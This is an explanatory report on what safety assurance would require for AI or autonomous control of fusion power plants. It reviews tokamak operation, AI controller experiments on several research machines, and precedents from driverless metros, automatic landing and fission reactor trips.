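# Autonomous Control of Fusion Plants: What Safety Assurance Would Require

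## How a fusion plant is run, and what AI control would change

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most fusion power plant designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse to produce helium and a fast neutron. A thick blanket around the reaction would stop the neutrons, turn their energy into heat for a turbine and breed new tritium. The fuel reacts at a useful rate only above roughly 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of bare nuclei and free electrons. Contact with a wall would cool the plasma and damage the wall.

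The best-developed machine for confining hot plasma is the tokamak, a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields produced partly by a current in the plasma itself. Every tokamak needs fast computer control, and in recent years experimenters have used models trained on data or in simulation for parts of that control. Power plant developers would like to go further and run their plants with few people. Whether they can do so safely depends on what happens during a run, how quickly it can go wrong, and who or what controls it now.

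### One pulse, from first gas to ramp-down

Large coils around the tube of the ring make the strongest magnetic field, and other coils set the plasma's position and shape. A central solenoid, a tall coil in the hole of the ring, acts as one winding of a transformer, with the plasma as the other. A changing current in the solenoid drives a current through the plasma. The solenoid's current cannot keep changing indefinitely, so a tokamak that relies on it runs in pulses, although particle beams and radio waves can drive part of the plasma current instead.

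A pulse begins with an almost empty vessel. Valves let in a puff of gas, and the solenoid's voltage strips electrons from the atoms until the gas conducts. The control system then raises the plasma current along a preset curve while the coils shape the plasma. *Tokamak Operations* (Rimini, 2026), a talk by the head of tokamak operations at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, shows this on the Joint European Torus (JET), a large tokamak in Britain that closed in 2023. At 41.2 seconds on the machine's clock, the plasma still touched a solid limiter, and by 47.5 seconds the coils had shaped its edge to steer exhaust heat to the bottom of the vessel.

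Next comes the flat-top, the main part of a pulse, when the plasma current is held steady and power is produced. Beams of fast neutral atoms, microwaves and other radio waves bring the plasma to temperature. The usual yardstick is the triple product of density *n*, energy confinement time *τ* (how long the plasma keeps its heat) and ion temperature *T*. For deuterium and tritium at about 15 keV, or some 170 million degrees, Rimini gives the condition for a self-sustaining reaction as

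*n τ T* ≥ 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³.

Operators adjust fusion power through the same quantities. At a fixed temperature and fuel mix, power rises with the square of density, so adding gas or frozen fuel pellets raises it steeply. More heating raises the temperature and therefore the reaction rate, and changing the proportion of tritium also changes the output. External heating gives operators less control as the machine's performance improves, because the helium nuclei produced by fusion keep a fifth of the fusion energy in the plasma and heat it. If *Q* is fusion power divided by external heating power, this self-heating is *Q*/5 times the external heating. The two are equal at *Q* = 5. At *Q* = 10, self-heating is twice the external heating, which then supplies only a third of the total.

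A power plant would also need to run below full output. *Plant Operations R&D for Commercial Fusion Energy* (Waganer, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues, 2007), an interim report from an American design study, proposed levels of about 1% for checking systems at startup, 10% to match the heat that remains after shutdown, 50% as the minimum for running at partial power, and 100%.

The pulse ends with the ramp-down, the controlled lowering of plasma current and heat. This is delicate because the highest density a tokamak plasma can sustain falls with its current. Fuelling, heating and current therefore have to come down together, with the plasma's shape adjusted to match.

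| Phase | Main sensors | Main actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma formation | Magnetic loops, gas pressure gauges, cameras | Gas valves, central solenoid, often microwaves |
| Current rise | Magnetic sensors for current, position and shape; interferometer for density | Central solenoid, shaping coils, gas valves, early heating |
| Flat-top | The same, plus laser and light-based measurements of temperature, rotation and internal current | Neutral beams, microwaves and their steering mirrors, shaping coils, fuelling |
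| Power adjustment | Neutron counters, density and temperature measurements | Gas and pellets, fuel mix, heating power |
| Ramp-down | Magnetic sensors, density, radiated power | Central solenoid, shaping coils, stepwise cuts in heating, pumps and valves |

These instruments and actuators work at very different speeds. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga, Butt et al., 2025) lists the real-time equipment on DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego. Plasma current and shape reach the control system in under a millisecond, while fitted temperature and density profiles arrive every 20 milliseconds. Gas and shape commands take about 1 millisecond to affect the plasma, and changes to beam and microwave power take about 10. The mirrors that aim the microwaves take about 100 milliseconds, and a faster computer would not shorten that delay.

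### Instabilities and their speed

A disruption is a sudden loss of plasma confinement that puts large heat and mechanical loads on the machine. On JET the loss took a few milliseconds. Rimini shows a section of the vessel that melted, and reports that forces of around 500 tonnes could roll the whole vessel by up to half a centimetre. The cause may be an engineering fault, such as a control problem, or an instability in the plasma.

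One common route to a disruption starts with the plasma's shape. Designers stretch the plasma vertically because a tall cross-section performs better, but a tall plasma is unstable: a small drift upward or downward grows unless the coils push back at once. When control fails, the whole plasma runs into the top or bottom of the vessel, an event known as a vertical displacement. Rothstein and colleagues put the time scale at the order of a millisecond and, for the fastest cases, below one. They accordingly rule out their own machine-learning framework for this job, since it runs in cycles of a few milliseconds or more. (Conducting walls slow the motion, so the figure varies between machines.)

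Tearing modes take longer to develop. The magnetic field in a healthy tokamak forms nested closed surfaces. In a tearing mode, field lines at one of these surfaces break and rejoin into separate loops, called islands, through which heat leaks outward. A large island can cause a disruption. Islands typically grow over tens to hundreds of milliseconds in a machine of DIII-D's size. That is still close to the 100 milliseconds the steering mirrors need, so the DIII-D team tries to predict tearing modes and act before they form.

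Two lesser instabilities also matter for control. Edge-localised modes are bursts that throw heat and particles off the plasma's edge. A DIII-D model built to predict one rare kind had a median warning time of about 100 milliseconds. Alfvén eigenmodes are waves excited by fast particles, and operators can weaken them by cutting beam power, which takes at least about 5 milliseconds. The slowest task, shaping the temperature and density profiles across the plasma, takes more than 100 milliseconds. A person waiting for a signal needs a few tenths of a second to press a button, so most of this work must be automatic during a pulse.

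### Who does what in the control room

People therefore do most of their control work before and between pulses. At JET, according to Rimini, a Session Leader programmed the pulse in advance, including the current curve, heating, fuelling and adjustable protection settings. A scientific co-ordinator judged whether the results served the experiment. The Engineer in Charge, who did not have to be a plasma physicist, was ultimately responsible for the machine and for personnel safety during the session.

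Rothstein and colleagues describe a matching division in software. Level 1 algorithms read raw signals and compute hardware commands, such as the voltage a power supply must deliver to produce a wanted coil current. They correspond to the engineering teams that own the equipment. Level 2 algorithms turn raw signals into usable measurements, and general requests into specific ones, for instance by working out when each beam should switch on and off. They correspond to the physics operators, who work between the engineers and the scientists. Level 3 algorithms, which correspond to the experimentalists, compute the heating or fuelling that should achieve an objective such as a target plasma pressure.

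Requests passed down the levels can be refused. A physics operator may tell an experimentalist that a planned plasma cannot be achieved, and a Level 2 algorithm may reject a request for beam power that exceeds its configured limits. The levels are a convention that DIII-D does not enforce, and some of its algorithms span two of them.

The DIII-D team's machine-learning framework, PACMAN, sits entirely in Level 3. Its uses show how much the phrase "AI control" can cover. The edge-burst model only passed a probability to a separate algorithm. The tearing-mode model also produced a probability, but a simple threshold rule acted on it. Above 10%, the rule aimed one microwave source at the surface where the mode would form, and above 20% it aimed a second. Another model, trained by trial and error in simulation, set beam and microwave power directly, within fixed limits. An assessor has to ask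 which of these arrangements a developer means, because a wrong output has quite different consequences in each.

### Automatic, AI and unattended control

Automatic control means that a machine computes commands from measurements without a person approving each one. Every modern tokamak has it, mostly as conventional feedback that engineers can analyse on paper. An AI controller is one whose commands depend on a model trained on data or in simulation. Unattended operation means that the plant runs with no operator standing by to intervene. AI control and unattended operation do not require each other. DIII-D has run AI controllers with a fully staffed control room, and a plant could in principle run unattended on conventional controllers alone.

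AI may also work before the pulse, searching for good settings. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak named SPARC in Massachusetts, is exploring both this and real-time control with Google DeepMind. The company's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next* likens the search to planning a cross-country flight, and real-time control to flying the plane. People and conventional software have time to check settings chosen before the pulse, but only milliseconds to check a real-time control decision.

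AI is attractive partly because a power plant will provide less information about its plasma than an experiment does. Magnetic sensors will have to sit behind the tritium-breeding blanket, where Rimini expects coarser, noisier and later signals. The Princeton professor Egemen Kolemen argues in *In transition* (Morrow, 2026) that trained models can infer from cheap instruments much of what expensive ones would measure. Eugenio Schuster of Lehigh University describes there the many competing objectives that a controller must meet with a limited number of actuators. Both arguments are reasonable, but Kolemen's approach carries a risk. If the AI controller and the system that protects against its errors depend on the same few sensors, one failure can give both of them wrong readings.

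Waganer and colleagues aim for highly autonomous control with a minimal number of operators. They cite American rules that require five people on duty for a single fission unit at power: two senior operators, two operators and a technical adviser. Waganer suggested that by about the tenth fusion plant, around 2060, one senior operator might be enough, with experts on call elsewhere, but this was a comment in a working draft and not based on analysis. Rimini also wants a small engineering crew to run plants routinely in the long term, but expects prototype plants to run at first like the next generation of experiments.

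### Control, interlock and safety systems

The control system keeps the plasma on its intended course. A separate interlock system protects the machine from damage, and a safety system, separate from both, protects people and the environment. In Rimini's outline, the control system first tries to steer away from limits. If that fails, it tries to return the plasma to its normal course or bring it to a soft landing. Hardwired interlocks and disruption mitigation back up the control system, and nuclear safety functions back up those. Kolemen describes a similar set of layers to Morrow, with simpler methods around the AI and an outermost safety layer that uses no electronics. He says this is because machine-learning tools tend not to meet regulators' standards of reliability. Experimental machines have run only early versions of this arrangement.

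Protecting the machine and protecting people partly overlap. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) describes the vacuum vessel of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in southern France, as a first safety barrier, so damage to the vessel would be a safety concern as well as a repair expense.

A demand is an occasion on which a protective system has to act. The expected rate of unprotected events is roughly the number of demands per year multiplied by the chance that the protection fails on any one of them. For illustration, ten demands a year and one failure per thousand demands would give one unprotected event a century. An AI controller that ran the plasma closer to its limits could increase the number of demands, and so the rate of unprotected events, without any change to the protection.

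A safe state is a condition the plant can stay in without harm and without further action by a controller. A tokamak at flat-top is not in a safe state because its plasma needs continual correction to stay off the wall. This makes doing nothing a poor default. PACMAN sends no command when an essential measurement is missing or two controllers send conflicting requests, but Rothstein and colleagues concede that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest later versions might start a prepared ramp-down instead.

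### Stellarators and pulsed inertial machines

Other types of fusion machine need different kinds of control. A stellarator also holds plasma in a ring, but complicated, twisted external coils supply nearly all of its field. It needs no large plasma current, so it largely avoids the disruptions that such a current brings and can run continuously, but it is harder to build. In inertial fusion, lasers or other drivers compress a small quantity of fuel that holds together for nanoseconds or less. That is too short a time to steer the plasma, so control consists of preparing each shot (timing, beam alignment and target tracking), and stopping means not firing the next one. The National Ignition Facility in California takes days to set up a major shot, whereas a plant concept that Morrow describes would inject about ten targets a second. The American company Helion uses an approach between those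 of stellarators and inertial fusion. OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa* explains that Helion's capacitors discharge into coils that compress a plasma, whose expansion is meant to drive current back into the capacitors without a steam turbine.

### How near a power plant is

As of early December 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it used. The National Ignition Facility has obtained more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the target, which is a less demanding standard.

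SPARC may be the next machine to pass that lower bar. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) wrote for the company in August that operation would start "in coming months", with a simple first plasma and then pulses of rising power. By the end of September, the company's chief scientist was giving 2027 as the switch-on year, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (2026). The company has also given 2027 as the year for net fusion energy. Rimini's experience suggests caution, because integrated commissioning up to first plasma and basic operation takes at least two years on present machines.

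ITER is further off. Its builders placed the seventh of nine vessel modules on 25–26 November, and Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reports that the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027. Rimini lists first plasma for 2033. Research is due to begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. ITER will not generate electricity. Rimini's table lists first plasma in 2028 for China's BEST tokamak, which will also burn tritium.

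Helion's Orion, under construction in Washington State, has the earliest target date of the planned commercial plants. According to UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*, the company still aims to supply Microsoft by 2028, but Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, had reported in September that it was hedging on its timeline. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to open its first ARC plant in Chesterfield County, Virginia, in the early 2030s. The plant is expected to produce 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and about 400 megawatts of net electricity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems in $1 Billion*, and Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, told the *Financial Times* that no fusion plant would connect to a grid within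 five to ten years.

Even if the company meets its dates, whoever trains an AI controller for ARC will have only a few years of SPARC data. After JET's staff replaced the graphite components of its wall with metal in 2011, they needed about ten years to learn how to run what Rimini called "almost a new machine".

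## What AI controllers have done on experimental machines

On research machines, AI controllers have held a plasma's shape, corrected its height, adjusted its heating and kept it away from instabilities. Where the experimenters give times, the AI was in control for a tenth of a second to a few seconds, and conventional software ran the rest of the pulse. The value of such a result to an assessor depends on which commands the AI issued, for how long, in how many pulses, and what the conventional software continued to do.

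### Shape control on TCV

A conventional shape controller first reconstructs the plasma's outline from magnetic sensors, then calculates coil commands to bring it closer to the desired outline. On TCV, a mid-sized tokamak in Switzerland, a neural network did both jobs at once, as Degrave and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* in 2022. They trained the network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that raise it. The network then used readings from TCV's magnetic sensors to command all 19 of the tokamak's control coils. It held plasmas of several shapes and, in one demonstration, two separate plasmas in the vessel at the same time.

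In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) call this the first demonstration that reinforcement learning can operate a tokamak. It did not cover a whole pulse, because conventional controllers formed each plasma and held it until a preset handover, and TCV's plasmas last about three seconds at most. Skipping the reconstruction also makes the controller harder to check, because a network that goes straight from sensors to coils gives engineers no intermediate outline of the plasma to inspect.

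### How a simulator trains a controller

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to DIII-D, which is nearly twice the size of TCV. Most of the team work for Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg.

1. The team sets up a simulated DIII-D. A program called NSFsim calculates the magnetic field, the plasma's shape and the flow of heat through the plasma, and a further model reproduces the power supplies that feed the coils.
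2. Each practice run starts from a plasma state taken from past DIII-D pulses. One controller had 119 such states from five pulses, and later ones had 2,230 from fourteen. The team varies the plasma's temperature and the coil currents at random and adds noise to the sensor readings, so that the controller cannot rely on one exact plasma.
3. Every simulated millisecond, a small neural network called the actor reads the magnetic sensors and coil currents and issues 18 commands, one for each shaping coil. The simulator works out how the plasma responds.
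4. A formula scores the result. If Δ is the distance from the target in centimetres, the score is

   *r* = 2 / (1 + 19^(Δ/8)).

The team trains the controller, a network called the actor, in simulation and scores how closely the plasma matches its target. A perfect match scores 1, an error of 4 centimetres about 0.37 and an error of 8 centimetres 0.1. The team scores the outline, the centre and the X-point (where the plasma's boundary crosses itself and exhaust leaves the plasma) separately, then combines the scores so that the worst one counts most. A run ends after one second, or earlier if the plasma strays more than 16 centimetres from its target. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the total future score that will follow from a command. During training it receives exact values, including the true outline, which the actor never receives. The training program adjusts the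 actor towards commands that the critic rates highly. Each further millisecond into the future multiplies a score's weight by 0.9, so the controller in effect optimises over about the next 10 milliseconds. After some 500,000 steps, or a little over eight minutes of simulated plasma, the team installs only the actor in DIII-D's control system, where it issues new commands every 250 microseconds.

Training takes less than a day on a small computing cluster. According to Subbotin and colleagues, the random variation in the second step also defines the range of plasmas in which the controller should be reliable. They suggest that a power plant could treat everything outside that range as a failure and trigger machine protection. The range would then serve as a first draft of the controller's operating domain, although it describes simulated plasmas and a real one may behave differently within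 it.

### Three seconds on DIII-D

The controller ran for half a second in its first test on DIII-D and for three seconds in the next pulse, three times the length of a practice run. In the longer pulse, it kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Stronger heating than in the reference pulse raised the plasma pressure, and the network drove 15% less total current through the coils than in that pulse. The team also switched off DIII-D's separate fast controller for vertical position during the three-second pulse, with no visible loss of quality.

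The team had not modelled the external heating, so the simulated plasmas cooled during each practice run. As a result, the plasma on the real machine sat too near the wall. The team fixed this by training the next controllers on runs that each held the pressure constant, but at a value that varied between runs. On the machine, changes in beam power then had no visible effect on the plasma's centre or X-point.

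Over 11 pulses with the improved controllers, one controller kept the mean error of the outline below 1.2 centimetres in most cases. The vertical position of the X-point was typically off by about 4 centimetres. The team used only the last 100 milliseconds of each period of control for these figures, to exclude transient effects. That is a fair way to measure steady accuracy, but it leaves out the moments after a handover, which matter a lot when designing the protection.

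Conventional software formed the plasma, and the AI could take over partway through a pulse, often near the end of one that served another experiment. The company's chief executive, Aleksei Zolotarev, says in NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion* that the work involved only the poloidal coils, which shape and position the plasma. The AI did not control the heating.

Sorokin and colleagues then trained a controller to follow changing plasma shapes while sensors were missing. They chose 120 varied shapes from more than 329,000 recorded DIII-D plasmas and switched the target shape every quarter of a second in simulation. In each practice run they blanked out about 30% of the magnetic sensors at random. On DIII-D, 33 of the 114 relevant sensors were out of service. In two pulses on the machine, the controller held two different plasma positions and moved the X-point by 5 centimetres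 on command.

DIII-D's conventional controller was more accurate than the AI on the same targets in a second, independent simulator. In one case its mean shape error was 1.9 centimetres, against 4.5 for the AI. The AI's X-point error in that case rose from 2.8 centimetres in the simulator to 6.9 on the real machine. The team suspects a steady offset in the raw magnetic readings, which the conventional reconstruction is calibrated to correct. The operators knew before each pulse which sensors were out, and kept that list unchanged during the pulse. These two pulses did not test the harder case of a sensor that fails or drifts during a pulse.

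### Vertical position on EXL-50U, and a hybrid on MAST Upgrade

PACMAN, the DIII-D framework, is too slow to catch a vertical displacement, but a small dedicated controller can work faster. Xing, Ma and colleagues tested one on EXL-50U, which the Chinese company ENN runs near Beijing (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). In a recent series of 251 pulses on the machine, 38% ended in a disruption, and vertical displacements accounted for 77% of those disruptions.

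The network's basic design has one input, the plasma's height, and one output, the voltage on the coil that corrects it. The team trained it in a simulator reconstructed from a single past pulse, then let it take over control during more than ten real pulses. For seven pulses, they compared 100 milliseconds under the conventional controller with the next 100 milliseconds under AI control. Typical errors were 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the AI used less voltage in all seven. In one pulse, AI control lasted 200 milliseconds and continued into the ramp-down, where the plasma drifted and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attributed this to the falling plasma current, which differed from the conditions the network had trained on. The conventional system took over again at the end of the window.

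MAST Upgrade, a spherical tokamak in Britain, has a conventional controller that uses sets of coil-current changes, each of which shifts one feature of the plasma's shape and leaves the others alone. Engineers normally calculate these sets before the pulse for a few expected shapes. In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to recalculate them about every 5 milliseconds as the plasma changed. They kept the conventional controller and did not change its feedback calculation or the machine protection.

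They ran four pulses:

- A steady shape ran for its full programmed time, with the networks in use from 185 milliseconds.
- A pulse with deliberate shape changes stopped at 563 milliseconds, when a protection system for wall-mounted probes tripped. The team does not blame the networks.
- A pulse that stretched the plasma and moved its exhaust reached the wanted shape but lost control of it about 230 milliseconds after the networks took over. The simulation run beforehand had not shown the interaction near the exhaust region that caused this.
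- In a stress test the networks supplied the recipes for all seven shape measurements from 150 milliseconds to the planned ramp-down at 1 second. Tracking was rougher, with two temporary departures from the target.

Amorisco and colleagues did not set out to show better performance than the conventional recipes, but their design is attractive for assurance because an engineer can compare each recipe with a physics calculation and trace how the controller used it. An inspectable controller can still lose the plasma, as happened in the third pulse.

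*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists several Asian machines under AI control, including EAST and HL-3 in China and KSTAR in South Korea, but the list mixes different kinds of evidence. For example, one study cited for EXL-50U has "simulation environment" in its title. Amorisco and colleagues count HL-3, along with TCV and DIII-D, among the machines where reinforcement learning has controlled real plasmas. On EAST, neural networks have adjusted the settings of a conventional vertical controller during the pulse.

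The KSTAR experiments used AI before the pulse. In work published in 2021, Seo and colleagues trained a network on past pulses to imitate the machine, then used that network as the simulator for reinforcement learning. The resulting AI chose heating and other settings to reach a target plasma pressure. KSTAR then ran those settings as a fixed schedule, so the AI could not respond if the plasma departed from it.

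### Heating and instabilities on DIII-D

Seo was also first author of the best-known experiment on avoiding an instability, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024. The team trained a network on past DIII-D pulses to predict the likelihood of a tearing mode, and again used the learned model as the simulator for training the controller. The controller adjusted beam power and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high while the predicted likelihood stayed below a threshold. On DIII-D, it kept the plasma stable under conditions that favour tearing modes. A controller trained this way won't learn to avoid a route to a tearing mode that is missing from the model, so evidence that it works has to come from real pulses.

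PACMAN is software that brings several such models together. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes five experiments and names four others, including one with a reinforcement-learning controller for tearing modes. The five differ in what they measure, what they command, and their speed. A cycle is the time between one set of commands and the next, and the model's calculation takes up only part of it.

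| Task | Main inputs | AI-based commands | Cycle time | Model's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma pressure and internal heat barriers | Temperature and magnetic-field profiles, current heating | Beam and microwave power | 50 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Avoiding tearing modes | Fitted profiles, heating power, plasma shape | Aim of microwave mirrors | Under 10 ms (target) | 0.6 ms |
| Predicting edge bursts | Turbulence, density, temperature gradients, light | None; a separate algorithm acts | 2 ms | 0.2 ms |
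| Weakening Alfvén eigenmodes | Microwave emission from electrons | Beam power | About 5 ms | 0.65 ms |
| Shaping the plasma's profiles | Fitted profiles, plasma current, magnetic field | Beam power and torque, microwaves, gas | 20 ms | 15 ms |

The pressure controller, the only one of the five to use reinforcement learning, had four networks. One checked the plasma for internal barriers, narrow layers that hold heat in unusually well, and selected which of the other three should set the heating. The profile controller used a network to simplify its description of the plasma, and a conventional optimiser then searched for the best commands. The Alfvén controller, simpler still, used a network to estimate the strength of the waves and a proportional rule to change the beam power according to the gap between that estimate and the target.

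For tearing modes, the network estimates the risk over a period that the user chooses. Microwave sources called gyrotrons drive current away from the plasma's centre until the risk passes their switching thresholds of 10% and 20%. A filter smooths the risk estimate so that one bad reading does not swing a mirror. Engineers can check the switching rule completely, but the percentage is harder to check, because a 10% estimate is accurate only if a mode would follow about one such prediction in ten. A developer would have to show this with pulses that the model had not trained on, and allow for the modes that the gyrotrons prevented.

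Hiro Farre Kaga, one of the framework's lead authors, argues in SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* that only learned models are fast enough to describe plasma behaviour within milliseconds. The calculation times in the table support his claim about speed but are little evidence of reliability. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* leaves detailed results to separate papers and doesn't give the number of pulses for each controller or how long control lasted. Chip.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie* (2026) reports that PACMAN detected a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds in advance and controlled six heating systems at once. Neither figure appears in the technical paper, so a safety argument should not use them without a better source.

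### Startup, power adjustment and shutdown

Nearly all of these experiments used plasmas that conventional controllers had already formed, and most took place during flat-top. A power plant's AI would also have to start the plasma, change its power and shut it down.

The most complete attempt at AI control of startup is a simulation. Adishchev and colleagues trained one controller to take a small, newly formed plasma on EAST and raise its current and density while forming the two X-points of its final shape. A conventional controller kept the plasma vertically stable. In 1,024 simulated startups, the AI reached a plasma with X-points in 86% and still held it at the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. For target currents above 300 kiloamperes, the share still held at the end fell to 28%. The team regards target currents below 300 kiloamperes as reliably reachable, but about a quarter of those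 runs also failed before the end. They describe the controller as a tool for designing pulses that is not yet accurate enough for real-time use. The nearest result on a real machine is PACMAN's Alfvén controller, which adjusted beam power while DIII-D's plasma current was rising.

Power adjustment has a closer experimental counterpart. PACMAN's pressure controller had to follow a changing target for plasma pressure, and at power-plant temperatures fusion power rises roughly with the square of pressure. However, following a pressure target in a deuterium plasma is easier than following a power target in a burning plasma, where a change in fusion power also changes the heating.

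There is less evidence on shutdown. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to design ramp-downs for TCV, but that planning takes place before the pulse. In the experiments covered here, AI controlled a ramp-down in real time only during the last 100 milliseconds of the EXL-50U window, where it did worse than at flat-top.

None of these experiments used tritium. A deuterium plasma in a machine of DIII-D's size produces at most a few tens of kilowatts of fusion power, whereas Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects 1.1 gigawatts from ARC. No AI controller in this record has therefore handled a plasma that supplied a substantial part of its own heating. None has run a whole pulse, from first gas to the end of the ramp-down. The longest stated period of direct AI control is the three seconds on DIII-D, during a single pulse in which the AI controlled only the plasma's shape and position.

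## What other plants had to prove before running without operators

A three-second record is very little evidence for handing a power plant over to a machine. Machines have taken over work that people used to do in metros, airliners, fission reactors, a chemical plant and robotaxis, and each time someone had to decide how much evidence was enough. That decision depended heavily on whether the machine could reach a safe state quickly and passively, meaning without power, computation or a person. It also depended on how many hours the machine had already run.

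Hours matter because a longer run without failure supports a claim of a lower failure rate. If failures occur at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*. Running for 3,000 hours without a failure therefore supports a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The claim holds only for the same version of the system under the same conditions.

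### Driverless metros

Railway engineers grade metro lines by how much of the driver's work the system does. The scale in SIST (2014), the Slovenian edition of a European standard for urban train control, runs from GOA1, non-automated, to GOA4, unattended. At GOA2, the train drives itself between stations while a driver in the cab watches the track and handles problems. At GOA3, there is no driver, but an attendant stays on board.

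IEC 62267, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the two highest grades of train automation, covers only the safety requirements that compensate for the missing driver or attendant, on track that no other traffic uses (IEC, 2009). A driver looks out for people on the line, checks that nobody is caught in a door and talks to passengers when the train stops in a tunnel. The applicant has to replace each of these duties, for example with platform doors, obstacle detectors or an intercom to the control centre. A 2005 forerunner sets out the order of work: define the system and its conditions of use, analyse the top-level hazards, then derive the safety requirements (IEC, 2005). The European edition, *EN 62267:2009*, has clauses on verifying safety and on upgrading existing lines (CENELEC, 2009). Upgrading is probably the closer parallel for fusion, since the owners of the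 first plants are likely to open with a full crew and ask later to reduce it.

A train's safe state is to be stopped. Most trains need air pressure or electricity to hold the brakes off, so the brakes come on if that supply fails. A train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 1.2 metres per second squared would stop in about 19 seconds. But if a train catches fire in a tunnel, passengers are usually better off if it continues to the next station.

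National or local rail authorities approve each line, often with a report from an independent assessor. Driverless lines have run since the early 1980s, and their total length worldwide passed 1,000 kilometres in 2018. Serious accidents have been rare, but in 1993 a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at its terminus and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people. In 2019 a train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. Japan's transport safety investigators traced the Yokohama accident to a broken wire that should have carried the direction command to the motors. When the signal disappeared, the motor controller kept the last direction it had received. PACMAN's rule of sending no new command when a measurement is missing carries a similar risk.

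### Automatic landing

Automatic landing is the best precedent for the fast part of tokamak control, because an aircraft a few metres above the runway cannot simply stop. A British airliner, the Hawker Siddeley Trident, made the first automatic touchdown on a commercial passenger flight in 1965. Airlines first used such systems in good weather and gained permission to use them in fog only after collecting data. Pilots have stayed on board throughout, so this is a precedent for trusting a controller but offers little evidence about unattended operation.

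For landings in the worst visibility, regulators generally expect a fail-operational system, one that can complete the landing after a single fault. Such systems use two or three channels that compare their results and outvote or disconnect a faulty one. The rules also define an alert height, typically 30 to 60 metres above the runway. If a channel fails above that height, the crew normally abandons the landing and climbs away. If one fails below it, with perhaps 10 to 20 seconds left before touchdown, the remaining channels complete the landing.

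A tokamak could use the same idea. If a redundant sensor or power supply fails while the plasma current is still low, the control system can end the pulse with little consequence. Once the current is high, the remaining equipment must be able to ramp the plasma down.

Aviation authorities set their approval standards as probabilities. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. European rules for automatic landing also limit ordinary inaccuracy. Averaged over expected conditions, the chance of touching down too near the start of the runway must be no more than about one in a million. Demonstrating the first figure by flying would take some 3 billion failure-free hours, so manufacturers calculate how combinations of faults could lead to an accident. Suppose each of three channels has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during the last half-minute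 of a landing. The chance that at least two fail is then about 3 × (10⁻⁵)², or three in ten billion. This calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently, which they would not if they shared a sensor.

To assess the ordinary inaccuracy of automatic landings, aircraft manufacturers simulate large numbers of them with varied winds, weights and radio-beam errors, then check the simulator against a much smaller set of real landings. This works because engineers know the aerodynamics well. The DIII-D shape controller held the plasma too close to the wall after its makers left external heating out of their simulator. A fusion developer would have to rule out such omissions before relying on simulated pulses in the same way.

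Automatic landing requires approval of the airline, its crews and the runway as well as the aircraft, and an incident at Munich in 2011 shows why. The crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 let the aircraft land itself when the weather did not require controllers to keep other traffic clear of the runway's guidance beam. A departing aircraft disturbed the beam, and the 777 veered off the runway. No equipment had failed, but the aircraft was outside the conditions that the approval assumed. For an AI controller, that would mean running outside its operating domain.

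In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was on an automatic approach to Amsterdam when one of its two radio altimeters gave a false reading of about minus 2 metres. The automatic throttle used only that altimeter and cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The autopilot used the other altimeter and held the approach path. Nothing on board made the two systems use the same height. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and the crash killed nine people. A similar conflict could occur in a tokamak whose heating and shape controllers use separate plasma measurements.

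### Fission: automatic trip and the move towards autonomy

Every commercial fission reactor has an automatic trip. In a pressurised-water reactor, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets holding up the control rods when a measurement such as neutron flux or coolant pressure crosses a set limit. The rods then fall into the core within a few seconds, as they also do in a power cut.

The trip stops only the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel still produces heat at about 6% of full power immediately afterwards, and the plant has to keep removing that heat for a long time. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed during the earthquake, but three melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

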